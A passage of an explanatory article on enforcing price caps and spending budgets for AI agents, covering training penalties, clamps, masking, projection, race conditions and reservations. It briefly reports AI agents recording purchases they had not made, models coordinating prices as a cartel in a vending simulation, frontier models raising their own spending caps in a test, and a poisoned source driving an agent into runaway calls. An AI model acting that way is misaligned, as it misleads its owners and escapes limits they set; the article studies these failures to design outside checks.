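Later agents seem to have done better. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson as saying that the shop was running so well after six months that it had become a bit boring. He gave no figures, and his company builds these agents. Before a conference, about 25 Fortune journalists tested another of the company's agents, which had to buy supplies for the attendees. It rejected a forged letter claiming official approval for a request. But when dozens of requests came in at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded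 purchases it hadn't made. An agent that makes mistakes like this can't be trusted to keep the record of its remaining budget.

### A penalty during training

In its first report on the shop, Anthropic suggested that reinforcement learning might eventually help, by rewarding sound business decisions and discouraging sales at a loss. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a score for them and adjusts itself to score higher. Researchers often describe such a task as a Markov decision process, a series of situations in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current situation and the action taken. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a limit:

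maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] over all policies π

subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

| Symbol | Meaning | For a ride company with a $60 cap |
|---|---|---|
| π | The policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation | The pricing model |
| t | The number of the step | First trip of the day, second trip and so on |
| sₜ | The situation at step t | Time, place, weather, number of riders waiting |
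| aₜ | The action at step t | The fare |
| r(sₜ, aₜ) | The reward for that action | The profit on the trip |
| c(sₜ, aₜ) | The cost of that action | 1 if the fare is above $60, otherwise 0 |
| γ | A discount factor from 0 to 1, which can give later steps less weight | 1, so all trips count equally |
| Σ | The sum over all steps | The total for one day |
| E | The expected value, or long-run average, when the program follows π | The average over many days |
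| d | The highest expected cost allowed | 10 overcharged trips a day |

The program searches for the most profitable way to set fares while breaking the cap on at most ten trips a day *on average*. Suppose the company sells 1,000 trips a day. A pricing model that overcharges ten riders every day satisfies this constraint. So does one that overcharges nobody for 99 days and then, during a storm on the hundredth, overcharges all 1,000 riders, because it also averages ten a day.

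The average also depends on the weather in the training data. If the second model overcharges everyone on stormy days, it meets the limit as long as storms occur on no more than one day in a hundred. In a winter month with six stormy days out of 30, the same model would average 200 overcharged trips a day.

Setting d to zero helps in theory, because the cost is never negative and so its average can be zero only if the chance of a violation is zero. But this covers only the situations that can occur in training, and developers have to estimate the average from a limited number of simulated trips, which may not include a rare storm.

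To train a program under such a constraint, developers often turn the limit into a penalty. They combine both lines of the problem into one expression, known as the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] − λ × ( E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] − d )

The symbol λ (lambda) is the penalty for each unit of cost, and it can't be negative. Training alternates between changing the model's policy to increase L at the current penalty and adjusting the penalty itself. To adjust it, the training software compares the average cost with d, then raises λ if the cost is above d or lowers it if the cost is below d. If the model overcharges 14 riders a day and the allowance is ten, λ goes up and the next round of training penalizes overcharging more heavily.

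A simpler method is to choose a penalty in advance and leave it there. Suppose the best fare within the cap earns the company $12, and a fare above the cap earns $20. Breaking the cap is worth $8. With a penalty of 5, the two options score as follows:

within the cap: 12

above the cap: 20 − 5 = 15

The program learns to break the cap, because doing so still scores 3 more than complying. With a penalty of 9, breaking the cap scores only 11, so the program learns to comply. But in the storm example, where the model would charge $340 without the $60 cap, breaking the cap gains up to $280, and a penalty of 9 makes hardly any difference. A flat fine on a company, such as the Philippine refunds per route-week, has the same weakness.

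An adjustable λ doesn't remove this problem when the allowance is above zero. At any given penalty λ, the most profitable policy breaks the cap wherever doing so earns more than λ. Raising λ eliminates the least profitable violations first. The ten overcharges a day that remain will tend to be the most profitable ones, so a ride company would probably be overcharging the riders most desperate to get home.

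A penalty that grows with the overcharge works better. If the program loses two points for every dollar above $60, a $340 fare loses it 560 points and brings in at most $280 more, so no overcharge improves its score. A flat penalty can also work if it exceeds anything the program could gain from a violation. But the program may then learn to stay far below the cap, because a small mistake near the limit would bring such a large penalty.

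Even a well-chosen penalty affects only what the model learns during training. Once the company deploys the model, nothing penalizes a fare above the cap before the rider pays it. If training left the model with a slight error, it may charge $61 when the best permitted fare is $60.

### Whether capable models obey well enough

The main argument for trusting capable models is that violations are becoming rare, and that human sales staff also give discounts they shouldn't. Anthropic similarly argues that AI managers don't have to be perfect, only competitive with human performance at a lower cost. If an agent exceeds a shopper's $75 limit by $10 in 0.2% of purchases, the average loss is two cents per purchase, which many shoppers would accept for the convenience.

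This calculation assumes that violations are small and happen by chance. A seller who discovers a message that gets agents to overspend can send it to every agent that runs on the same model. The overspending rate from ordinary negotiations no longer applies then, just as the newsroom agent's good behaviour with a few colleagues didn't predict what 70 journalists would persuade it to do. Violations also have no upper limit. An agent that confuses a unit price with a total can be wrong by a factor of 50.

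Rare failures also add up. The flagship models in Liang and Xu's study made three loss-making contracts in 1,440 negotiations with each other. At that rate, a business that makes 17,000 decisions a day, like the fashion platform mentioned earlier, would have about 35 violations a day. The flagship models had no violations in 720 negotiations against copies of themselves, but that is too few to rule out a similar rate.

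Better models may reduce these rates further, but a model can be good at business without keeping to limits. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* ranks models by how much money they have after running a simulated vending machine for a year. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of about $15,500. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, averaged just over $8,000 from a starting balance of $500, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. In a version with competing machines, Opus 4.6 also coordinated prices with its rivals, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. A model that is better at making money may also be better at finding profitable actions that its instructions don't rule out.

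Instructions are still useful. An agent told its limit can look for a cheaper seller instead of repeatedly proposing purchases that a check refuses. A prompt or training may also be the only practical way to apply limits that depend on judgement, such as a rule against unreasonable discounts. But software can check a price cap with a single comparison. Even the profit check in Liang and Xu's experiment takes only a few lines of code, and the same code works for both flagship and baseline models, so a company would save very little by leaving it out for the better model.

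## Enforcing the cap outside the model

A cap is hard only if a program outside the model checks each proposal against it before any money moves. The program's developers have to decide what happens to a proposal above the cap and where between the model and the bank to run the check.

### What happens to a proposal above the cap

If the cap is $60 and the pricing model proposes $340, a clamp lowers the price to $60. This works well when the company sets the price itself and the proposal is sensible except for being too high. Clamps handle typing errors badly. Suppose a shop limits its purchasing software to 200 crates of apples per order, and an employee who wants four crates enters 4,000. A clamp would order 200 crates, whereas refusing the order would make someone recheck it.

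With *reject and retry*, the software refuses the proposal and lets the decision system make another. It checks each new proposal the same way and stops after a set number of attempts. A shopping agent with a $75 limit might propose a $90 dress, be refused, and then propose one for $72. If the refusal includes the limit, the agent learns it and could reveal it to a seller, as some buyers did in the negotiations that Zhu and colleagues ran. Leaving the limit out avoids this but may take a few more attempts.

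AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires a merchant that rejects a purchase to return a receipt with the error. The agent must not present the user's signed limits again until it has this receipt, because otherwise it could approve several purchases under one permission. This rule depends on the agent following it, so someone else still needs to be able to spot a second purchase.

Staff can also get past a limit on order size by splitting a refused order into smaller ones. In May 2018 a client of Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to move 3,516,027 shares to the firm from another bank, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and the largest investment firms. Citigroup planned to buy and sell that many shares at the day's closing price, so that the two trades would cancel out. The exchange refused the purchase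 because it exceeded a limit of €20 million per order. Citigroup's staff split it into two smaller orders, but only the first, for two million shares, reached the closing auction in time. The exchange had also refused the matching sale, and nobody noticed until the auction was over. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

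Splitting the order was legitimate here, and every order the exchange executed was within its limit. But an agent could get around a $75 limit the same way, by paying for a $90 dress in two instalments of $45, unless the software also limits the total. The loss occurred because the exchange handled each order separately, even though the purchase made sense only together with the sale. Software that rejects one of two linked proposals should also hold back the other.

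The software can also hold a proposal until a person approves it. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes how Stripe's consumer payment service, Link, does this for AI agents. The agent sends a spending request with some context, and the user reviews it on the web or in an app. If the user approves, Link gives the agent either a card number that works once or a payment token. Link can restrict either one to a set amount, currency and merchant, so the agent can't use approval for a $72 dress to spend $90. The agent never receives the details of the user's own card.

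If the person reviewing a payment can approve any amount, the cap isn't a hard limit. A company can avoid this by setting two limits. For instance, the software might pay up to $75 by itself, ask a manager to approve amounts above $75 and up to $200, and refuse anything higher. A request that nobody answers should expire unpaid, because otherwise payments would go through without approval whenever the manager was unavailable.

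Approvals take up people's attention. If the fashion platform with 17,000 pricing decisions a day escalated 1% of them, someone would have to review 170 prices a day. Link requires the user to approve each purchase, which is feasible for one shopper, but Stripe plans to let users decide when an agent may pay without asking. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for agents that handle money, describes a "delegated" level of autonomy, at which people set the policy and review transactions only occasionally. Nobody is then available to approve an exception, so the software has to refuse it.

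### Removing options before the choice

*Masking* removes the forbidden options before the decision system chooses. A model that picks from a list usually gives each option a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The mask sets the score of every forbidden option to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero, whereas an instruction in a prompt can only lower that probability.

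Suppose a pricing model chooses between four fares during a storm, and the cap is $60.

| Fare | Model alone | With a clamp | With a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 10% | 10% | 33.3% |
| $60 | 20% | 90% | 66.7% |
| $80 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| $340 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The clamp turns the two highest fares into $60, so the average fare is $58. The mask removes them and scales up the remaining probabilities, so the average is $53.33. Both methods enforce the cap, but the company would probably prefer the clamp, because the model gives high fares more probability, which suggests that most riders would pay $60.

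Masking is more useful for a buyer. If three shops sell the dress for $90, $82 and $74, a mask with a $75 limit leaves only the third, and the agent doesn't waste attempts on the others. The list also needs an option to buy nothing, in case every price is over the limit. Delivery may raise the $74 price to $79 at checkout, so the software also has to compare the final amount with the cap.

A language model that writes a price digit by digit has no list of options to mask. Its developers can instead give it a list of permitted prices to choose from, or check the price after the model writes it.

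Researchers in reinforcement learning call a filter of this kind a *shield*, particularly if it also checks what each action could lead to. Suppose a traveller allows $500 for a flight and a hotel. A $480 flight is under the limit but leaves only $20 for the hotel. If the cheapest hotel costs $90, a shield removes every flight above $410. This works only if the hotel still costs $90 when the agent books it. If the price rises to $120 after the agent has bought a $410 flight, a plain check can still stop the agent from overspending, but the remaining $90 won't cover a hotel.

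### Several prices under one limit

Some caps cover several prices at once. Suppose a ride company sells a trip in two legs, with a cap of $60 on each leg and $100 on the whole trip. The pricing model proposes $70 for the first leg and $50 for the second. If the software clamps each fare separately, it gets:

min(70, 60) + min(50, 60) = 60 + 50 = 110

Each fare is within its own cap, but the rider pays $10 too much for the trip. *Projection* solves this by replacing the proposal with the nearest set of prices that satisfies all the limits. If x and y are the two fares, the software has to

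minimise (x − 70)² + (y − 50)²

subject to x ≤ 60, y ≤ 60 and x + y ≤ 100

The first line is the squared distance between the new fares and the proposed ones. The proposed fares add up to $120, so the software has to remove $20. Because the formula squares each change, two equal cuts give a smaller squared distance than one large and one small cut (10² + 10² is 200, while 15² + 5² is 250). Taking $10 off each fare gives the nearest permitted pair, $60 and $40, which add up to $100 and are both within the $60 cap.

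Equal cuts don't always work. If the model proposes $80 and $40, equal cuts give $70 and $30, which leaves the first leg over its cap. The nearest permitted pair is again $60 and $40. For more than a few prices, developers generally use a standard optimisation program to do the calculation.

The order of the steps matters too. If the software first clamps $70 and $50 to $60 and $50 and then takes $5 off each, it gets $55 and $45. The rider still pays $100, but these fares are further from the proposal than $60 and $40.

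Which pair is nearest also depends on how the company measures distance. If it wants to keep the second fare closer to $50, it can multiply (y − 50)² by four, and the nearest pair becomes $54 and $46. Both pairs obey the cap, so choosing between them is a commercial decision.

Sometimes no permitted prices exist. If the company also had a minimum fare of $55 per leg, the cheapest trip would cost $110, and the software would have to refuse the sale. Rounding can also push a total slightly over a cap. Prices of 66.666..., 16.666... and 16.666... add up to exactly 100, but after rounding to the nearest cent they add up to 100.01. The program should therefore check the prices against every cap after the projection and the rounding.

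### Where the check runs

The same comparison can run in the company's application, in a *policy engine* (a program that checks an agent's actions against rules), in a wallet or card, or at a payment network or exchange.

| Enforcement point | Information it has | Information it lacks | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The product, the customer, the proposed price and past prices | Fees that other programs add later, and sales that bypass the application | The company that sets the price or places the order |
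| Policy engine | The action an agent requests and the amount it enters | The final bill, and actions that don't state an amount | The company that runs the agent |
| Wallet or card | The amount, currency and recipient of each payment | Usually the goods, the user's instruction and payments from other accounts | The wallet provider or card issuer, with limits that the owner sets |
| Payment network or exchange | Each payment or order that arrives, from any customer | The purpose of the order, and usually whether several orders belong together | The network or exchange |

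The application has the most information. It's usually the only place where software can check a relative cap such as California's 10% limit, because the check needs the earlier price of the same product. But the developers who change the pricing model can often change the check as well.

An AI agent acts by calling tools, which are functions with named inputs, such as a payment tool that takes an amount, a currency and a merchant. A policy engine sits between the agent and the tools and checks each request. If the agent requests a $90 payment and a rule forbids payments above $75, the engine refuses the request and the payment tool never runs. This works well as long as the request contains the right amount. If the agent enters $74 but the shop charges $90, the engine has approved a purchase that breaks the cap. An agent that operates a web browser may request only a click on the "Buy" button,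 which gives the engine no amount to check. Developers therefore have to make the payment tool the agent's only way to pay, and use a wallet or card that declines charges above $75.

Circle, which issues digital currencies tied to the dollar (USDC) and the euro (EURC), offers a wallet with such limits for agents. The owner sets maximums per transaction, day, week and month, and Circle rejects requests above them. If the owner sets nothing, a default limit of 100 USDC a month applies. The owner can also list the addresses that may receive money. The transfer limits cover only USDC and EURC, not any other currency in the wallet.

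Circle's documentation also describes a gap in complete mediation. On a blockchain, a wallet's owner can give a program an *allowance*, which lets it withdraw up to a set amount later. When an agent grants a new allowance through Circle, Circle counts the full amount towards the limits. But the limits don't cancel existing allowances. If the wallet gave a trading program an allowance of 500 USDC last year and the owner sets a monthly limit of 100 USDC today, the program can still withdraw 500 USDC, because its withdrawals don't go through Circle.

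Even if every payment goes through a wallet, the wallet can't check whether the agent bought the right thing. If Link restricts a card to $75 at one clothes shop, the agent can still spend $74 there on a hat the user didn't ask for.

AP2 divides the checking between several companies. When the user isn't present, the merchant checks the user's conditions on the goods. The provider of the payment details, and sometimes the payment network, then checks the conditions on the payment. These can include a budget, an amount range, permitted payees and a range of dates, according to an explainer by Eco.

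To protect the user's privacy, each company receives only the conditions it needs. In version 0.2 the agent works out which ones to disclose, although AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The check therefore depends on the company noticing when a relevant condition is missing. AP2 also allows one company to take on several or all of the roles. If the maker of the agent also supplies the payment details, a break-in at that company could affect both the agent and the check on it. It is hard to say how well this division of roles works in practice because, according to Mao and colleagues, AP2 had no widely adopted reference implementation in early 2026.

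A sensible place to enforce a hard cap is the last point where the information needed to check it is still available. For a $75 limit on a single purchase, that point is the wallet or card. For the $30 limit in Luitel's shirt example, it is the merchant, who has the list of goods. A limit with several conditions may need several checks.

These later checks protect buyers. A ride company that caps its own fares can't rely on them, because the rider's card issuer has no record that the trip should cost at most $60. The company has to run its final check in its own billing software.

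### Citigroup's order for $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, Citigroup's London trading firm sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake, despite checks in its order-entry program, its trading system and two monitoring teams. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial markets, describes what happened, as does the PRA's notice of the same day. A person entered the order, but the checks had the same job as limits placed outside a model.

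A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The order-entry program had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. One unit was worth more than $7,600, so the program created an order for $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

The trader then checked a field that normally showed the value of the order. The data feed for that field was down, so the program used −1 as the price of a unit and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected number. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

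At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 from hard blocks, which a trader couldn't override, and the other 646 came from soft blocks. The window had two buttons, one to cancel everything and one to override the soft warnings. The trader overrode them without scrolling down.

The hard blocks stopped any single stock order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, and cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. The soft blocks included limits of $50 million per stock order, 30% of a stock's average daily trading volume, and $100 million for the whole basket. The warning about the basket could have revealed the mistake, but it was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing price data, it also read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" instead of giving the total. A final window showed a total of about $196 billion,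 and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancel | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system refuses, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspends after selling has begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders with no suspension | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading system was set to sell the shares in small portions over the whole day. One of its controls suspended a stock once its price had moved by 15%. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody had reviewed it since. The FCA found that the old threshold would have suspended more orders.

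One of the two monitoring teams was covering for absent colleagues and didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders. The other had a system that filtered out most of the alerts, and it sent an email 20 minutes after the order had ended. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 09:07 and cancelled the order at 09:10. By then, a European share index had dropped just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

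Citigroup's controls and the trader's cancellation kept more than 99% of the order from being executed. But the shares Citigroup sold were worth 24 times the intended amount, and the total would have been higher if the system had sold faster or the trader had noticed later. The exchanges were poorly placed to catch the error because a limit on single orders, like the €20 million one in 2018, applies only to the small portions that reach the exchange.

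The main fault was the same as in the two-leg trip example. In London, Citigroup had a hard limit of $2 billion for each stock but none for the basket, so a basket of 349 stocks could reach $698 billion. Its New York desk had had a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, which stood at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled the entire order. London also had a hard limit of 95% of a stock's daily volume, but it applied only to orders sent straight to the market, and this order went through the trading algorithms.

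Within eleven days Citigroup added both limits and lowered the limit per stock from $2 billion to $250 million. The new basket limit cancels the order rather than clamping it, which is the right choice, since clamping would have sold $4 billion of shares for a trader who wanted to sell $58 million. The basket limit won't catch every such mistake. If a trader who meant to sell $500,000 typed that number into the wrong field, the order would come to about $3.8 billion and pass the basket limit, although the other limits might stop parts of it.

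The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling early. The PRA's fine also covers weaknesses in the firm's controls going back to April 2018.

### Who may change the cap

One of those weaknesses concerned a program that quotes prices to Citigroup's clients. The program had a limit on the size of a quote, and traders needed approval from an internal risk council to change it. Between January 2020 and February 2021, they changed it about 985 times without asking the council. They didn't know they needed approval, and only 31 of the changes raised the limit, so this looks more like ignorance than abuse. Still, a limit that its users can raise whenever they want is a soft guardrail, even if the software enforces the current value perfectly.

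AI agents can do the same. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, October 2026) reported that nine of ten frontier models, the most capable available, raised their own spending cap in at least one run of a controlled test.

An agent must therefore have no control over the cap that restricts it. It can have permission to make payments and request a higher limit, but a person should decide whether to raise the limit, using a system the agent can't access. This is inconvenient when the request is reasonable. For example, an agent that finds the last two concert tickets for $10 over the limit may lose them because its user is on a plane and can't approve the increase.

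The rule also has to cover the numbers used to set the cap. A cap based on the agent's own past prices would have the same weakness as Uber's emergency ceiling in New York. The agent should therefore have no influence on the reference price, or on the signal that turns an emergency cap on or off.

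## Enforcing budgets that add up over many decisions

A limit of $75 per purchase doesn't stop an agent from buying a $70 dress every hour. For that, its owner needs a *cumulative cap*, a limit on the total of many decisions, such as spending per day. The rule is still short:

approve if amount spent so far + new amount ≤ cap

Like a cap on an average fare, this check needs a record of earlier transactions. The cap stays the same all day, but the amount spent changes with every purchase, so the check is correct only if the record already includes every earlier purchase.

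If a $100 daily budget resets at midnight, an agent can spend $100 at 11:59 p.m. and another $100 two minutes later. According to Stripe's *Spending controls*, daily limits on cards issued through Stripe reset at midnight UTC, which is late afternoon in San Francisco. A rolling window prevents this double spending by counting everything spent in the previous 24 hours. Cloudflare offers both fixed and rolling windows in its gateway between a company's software and the AI models it pays for, according to *Spend limits*.

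### Two purchases that read the same balance

Suppose two agents share a $100 daily budget, and both want to spend $60 at almost the same moment.

| Step | What happens | Total in the record | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A's check reads the total | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | Agent B's check reads the total | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | A's check finds that 0 + 60 ≤ 100, and A pays | $0 | $60 |
| 4 | B's check finds that 0 + 60 ≤ 100, and B pays | $0 | $120 |
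| 5 | A's program writes 0 + 60 into the record | $60 | $120 |
| 6 | B's program writes 0 + 60 into the record | $60 | $120 |

Programmers call this a *race condition* because the result depends on which program reaches each step first. Both checks calculated correctly, but they used a total that was about to change. If B's check had read the total after step 5, it would have rejected the purchase.

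The overspending can continue after the race. The record now shows $60, so a later $40 purchase also passes, bringing the actual total to $160. The initial overspend also grows with the number of agents. Twenty agents that all read a recorded total of zero could together spend $1,200.

### How far spending can run past the limit

A single agent can overspend too if the record is late. A rough estimate is:

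overshoot = spending rate × delay in the record

If spending runs at $100 a second and the delay is 30 seconds, the total can exceed the budget by $3,000. The overshoot depends on the spending rate when the budget runs out, which may be far above the monthly average if an agent is stuck in a loop.

Cloudflare describes its limits as "eventually consistent", which means that the record of spending can be out of date but later becomes correct. The gateway adds a request's cost only after the request finishes, so a burst of requests can exceed the budget. If a company has used $99 of a $100 budget and 200 requests costing 50 cents each arrive together, all of them can pass, bringing the total to $199.

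Other providers have similar delays. OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that enforcement is not instantaneous and that spending can "slightly exceed" the limit, but gives no figure. Google introduced spending caps for its Gemini models with a delay of about ten minutes and made customers responsible for any overspending during that time (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). Stripe says its card totals can lag by up to 30 seconds. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, updates its older budget tool up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart.

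For an agent that spends $1,000 an hour, those delays would allow the following:

| Control | Stated delay | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe card limits | Up to 30 seconds | Up to $8 |
| Gemini spending caps | About 10 minutes | About $167 |
| AWS budget tool | 8 to 12 hours between updates | $8,000 to $12,000 |

Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* advises customers to set the cap slightly below their true limit. The size of the gap depends on how fast the project can spend. At a maximum of $1 a second, a ten-minute delay in enforcing the cap can cost $600, so a customer with a true limit of $1,000 should set the cap at $400. Requests already under way when the cap takes effect can add to the bill, because Google lets them finish.

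This calculation needs a maximum spending rate, which the customer can set by limiting both the number of requests per minute and the cost of each one. The delayed cap is then still a hard limit, but at $1,000 rather than the $400 shown on the screen. Without a maximum rate, nobody can calculate the most the customer might pay.

AWS's new spend limits, which it is releasing to a limited number of customers, set "the most you'll pay per month" for a project. Customers can also choose controls that act earlier, based on a forecast. With these, AWS stops new resources from launching about seven days before the project would reach its limit, and pauses the most expensive resources about four days before. These controls suit costs that grow gradually, but an agent that starts looping may use up a week's budget before the forecast changes.

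AWS has a cruder rule for internet domains, under which customers with a spend limit can buy only one every 24 hours. AWS gives no reason, but the rule leaves a day for the spending record to update between purchases.

### Alerts and blocks

An alert notifies someone that spending has reached a set amount, whereas a block stops further spending. Heaton (2026), in *A billing alert is not a spending limit*, notes that if the email arrives at midnight on a Saturday, spending may continue until someone reads it on Monday. The delay in the overshoot estimate then includes the weekend.

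The word "budget" can mean either a spend alert or a hard limit. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes an earlier description of the company's project budgets, in which requests continued "without interruption" after a project passed its monthly amount. OpenAI now offers both alerts and hard limits, and only a hard limit makes requests fail.

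Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, had set an alert at A$10 on his Google Cloud spending. An attacker still ran up a bill of A$25,672.86 (about US$18,400) overnight, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*. Months earlier, Davies had published a small web service that could call Google's AI models, and the attacker found its public address and sent it more than 60,000 requests. Google had charged A$10,000 to his credit card by the time he received the alert the next morning, and it charged another A$15,000 while he was talking to customer support.

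The requests cost less than 50 Australian cents each on average, so a cap on single requests would hardly have helped. Google had a cumulative limit of $2,000 on the account, but when spending passed $1,000, its system automatically moved the account to a higher tier with a limit between $20,000 and $100,000. Stephen and Babar present such upgrades as a convenience for growing customers. The upgrades also give the limit the same defect as Uber's emergency ceiling in New York, because heavy use raises it. Google seems to have waived the charge, and Davies's bank credited the payments that had gone through.

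A much larger case rests on weaker evidence. Mint's *When AI costs spiral* relays a consultant's account to Axios of an unnamed company that spent $500 million on Anthropic's Claude in one month after giving employees access without limits. If the figure is right, the company spent about $193 a second. At that rate, a block with a ten-minute delay would have overshot by roughly $116,000, which is a lot of money but a tiny fraction of what the company spent without one.

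Customers may still prefer an alert because a block can stop useful work. When a project reaches its spend limit, AWS stops all the project's resources and permanently deletes its data if the customer does nothing for 90 days. To help prevent accidental shutdowns, AWS rejects limits below $20 or its estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher. Cloudflare lets customers switch to a cheaper model when the budget for the main one runs out. This keeps the service running, but total spending is capped only if the cheaper model has a limit too.

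A developer can also use an alert to trigger a block. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* provides code that responds to a budget alert by switching off billing for the project, which ends every service in it, including the free ones. Google warns that costs can still exceed the budget because the alert arrives late. The Python version starts in a simulation mode for safe testing. Until the developer changes that setting, the code logs "Billing disabled. (Simulated)" but leaves billing on, so spending continues.

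### Reserving the money first

Faster records make the overshoot smaller, but they can't prevent the race between two agents. The remedy is to set money aside before each purchase:

1. Work out the most the purchase could cost.
2. In one indivisible step, check that spent + reserved + this maximum ≤ cap and, if so, add the maximum to the reserved amount.
3. Make the purchase.
4. Remove the reservation and add the actual cost to the amount spent.

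"Indivisible" means that no other program can change the record between the comparison and the update. Ordinary databases can do this. In the earlier example, Agent A reserves $60 before it pays. Agent B's request then fails the check because 0 + 60 + 60 is more than 100, even if it arrives a thousandth of a second later.

The guarantee is nearly as simple as the one for a clamp. Only step 2 can increase the sum of spent and reserved money, and it never raises that sum above the cap. Step 4 can't increase the sum as long as the purchase costs no more than its maximum. The reserved amount is never negative, so the amount spent can't exceed the cap either.

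A business can build this on top of card payments. Stripe can ask the business to approve each transaction, and the business's program can make the reservation before it replies. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* also describes single-use cards for individual tasks. If a company deducts $60 from its own budget record before giving an agent a card limited to $60, the card works as a reservation, and a delay in Stripe's running totals makes no difference.

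Reservations block some work that the budget could have covered. Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output, where a token is a short piece of text. A request has 10,000 input tokens and permits up to 40,000 output tokens:

maximum cost = 10,000 × $5/1,000,000 + 40,000 × $25/1,000,000 = $0.05 + $1.00 = $1.05

If the typical answer has only 2,000 tokens, the request costs $0.10. But under a $100 budget, only 95 such requests can run at once, because together they reserve $99.75. The 96th has to wait, although all 96 would probably cost less than $10 in total. The last dollar of the budget also goes unused because it is less than one reservation, even though it would pay for ten typical requests. Lowering the output limit reduces the reservation, but it cuts off the occasional long answer.

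A program may also crash after it has paid but before it has recorded the cost. The money then stays reserved until someone releases it. The reservation could expire automatically, but that would break the cap if the payment had gone through, so the software should first check with the payment provider.

### When the maximum cost is unknown

Without a reliable maximum, the software can't tell how much to reserve. On Google's developer forum, the thread *Why can the Gemini API in batching go into a negative balance?* describes a batch of requests that pushed a prepaid balance below zero. An unofficial reply attributes this to the unknown output length and a reporting delay of up to ten minutes. It recommends limiting the output in advance, which would also give the customer a maximum to reserve.

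Servers and storage cost money for as long as they exist. Software can reserve money for a server one hour at a time and shut it down if the next hour doesn't fit in the budget. Storage charges are harder to stop because ending them may require deleting the data. Google Cloud leaves such resources running when a cap takes effect and continues to charge for them.

An agent's task can also have no maximum total cost, even if every step is cheap. The security company Forcepoint demonstrated this in a 2026 simulation reported by SC Media. A research agent consulted a source that an attacker had filled with "related topics", and each lookup returned more topics to investigate. With no limits of its own, the agent made 500 calls at a simulated cost of $10. A second agent had a call budget, a limit on how deep it could follow topics, and a "circuit breaker" that stopped the run if the number of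 tasks grew too quickly. It made one call, at a simulated cost of $0.02.

Forcepoint, which sells security products, chose the numbers. The demonstration stopped at 500 calls and priced each at two cents, so the $10 total follows from the setup and isn't an estimate of what a real attack would cost. The lookup tool was simulated, and Forcepoint hadn't seen this attack in practice. The second agent had three safeguards at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The demonstration does show how to cap spending on a task. An agent limited to 20 calls of at most two cents each can't spend more than 40 cents, and software can reserve that amount before the task starts.

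A limit on the number of calls is less useful if the calls get more expensive. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, describes a conversation in which the first turn costs about $0.001 and the hundredth about $0.50, because the model processes more text each turn. If the cost rises evenly, the hundred turns cost about $25 in total. Twenty such conversations cost about $500, although no single request costs more than about $0.50.

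An agent can also run up large costs without an attacker. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a post on an AI company's blog, describes a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. An accounting agent at a financial company repeatedly tried to repair a corrupted value and spent about $50,000 in under an hour.

### Several records, agents or accounts

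A reservation prevents overspending only within the record that contains it. If a company keeps separate records in London and New York and applies the full $100 cap in each, its agents can spend $200 in total. The company can instead give each office $50, but London may then refuse a $60 purchase while New York still has unused money. A shared record avoids this, but every purchase has to wait for the record to be checked, and all spending has to stop when it is unavailable.

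Google's spending caps have this problem because each one applies to a single service in a single project. They cover four services, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). A company that uses all four in ten projects needs 40 caps. If each is $1,000, the total limit is $40,000. To keep the total to $1,000, the caps would have to average $25.

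Giving each agent its own budget raises the total in the same way. On Cloudflare's gateway, a company can set a budget for each agent, based on an identifier that the company's software attaches to each request. Fifty agents with $20 each can spend $1,000, and an agent that can start new agents or choose its own identifier can get another $20 whenever it runs out. Popov, in *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?*, proposes that advertising agents be prevented from resetting the count by moving money to a new channel or handing it to a second agent. Cloudflare's gateway blocks a request if any applicable limit has run out, so a company can also add a shared limit for all agents.

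People can also remove a cumulative cap by accident. If someone lifts a Google Cloud cap on the tenth of the month to finish a small job, the cap won't take effect again until the next month unless they also raise the amount. Moving a project to another billing account deletes its caps, and if one of them was blocking a service, the service starts incurring charges again.

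## What distribution shift does to a cap

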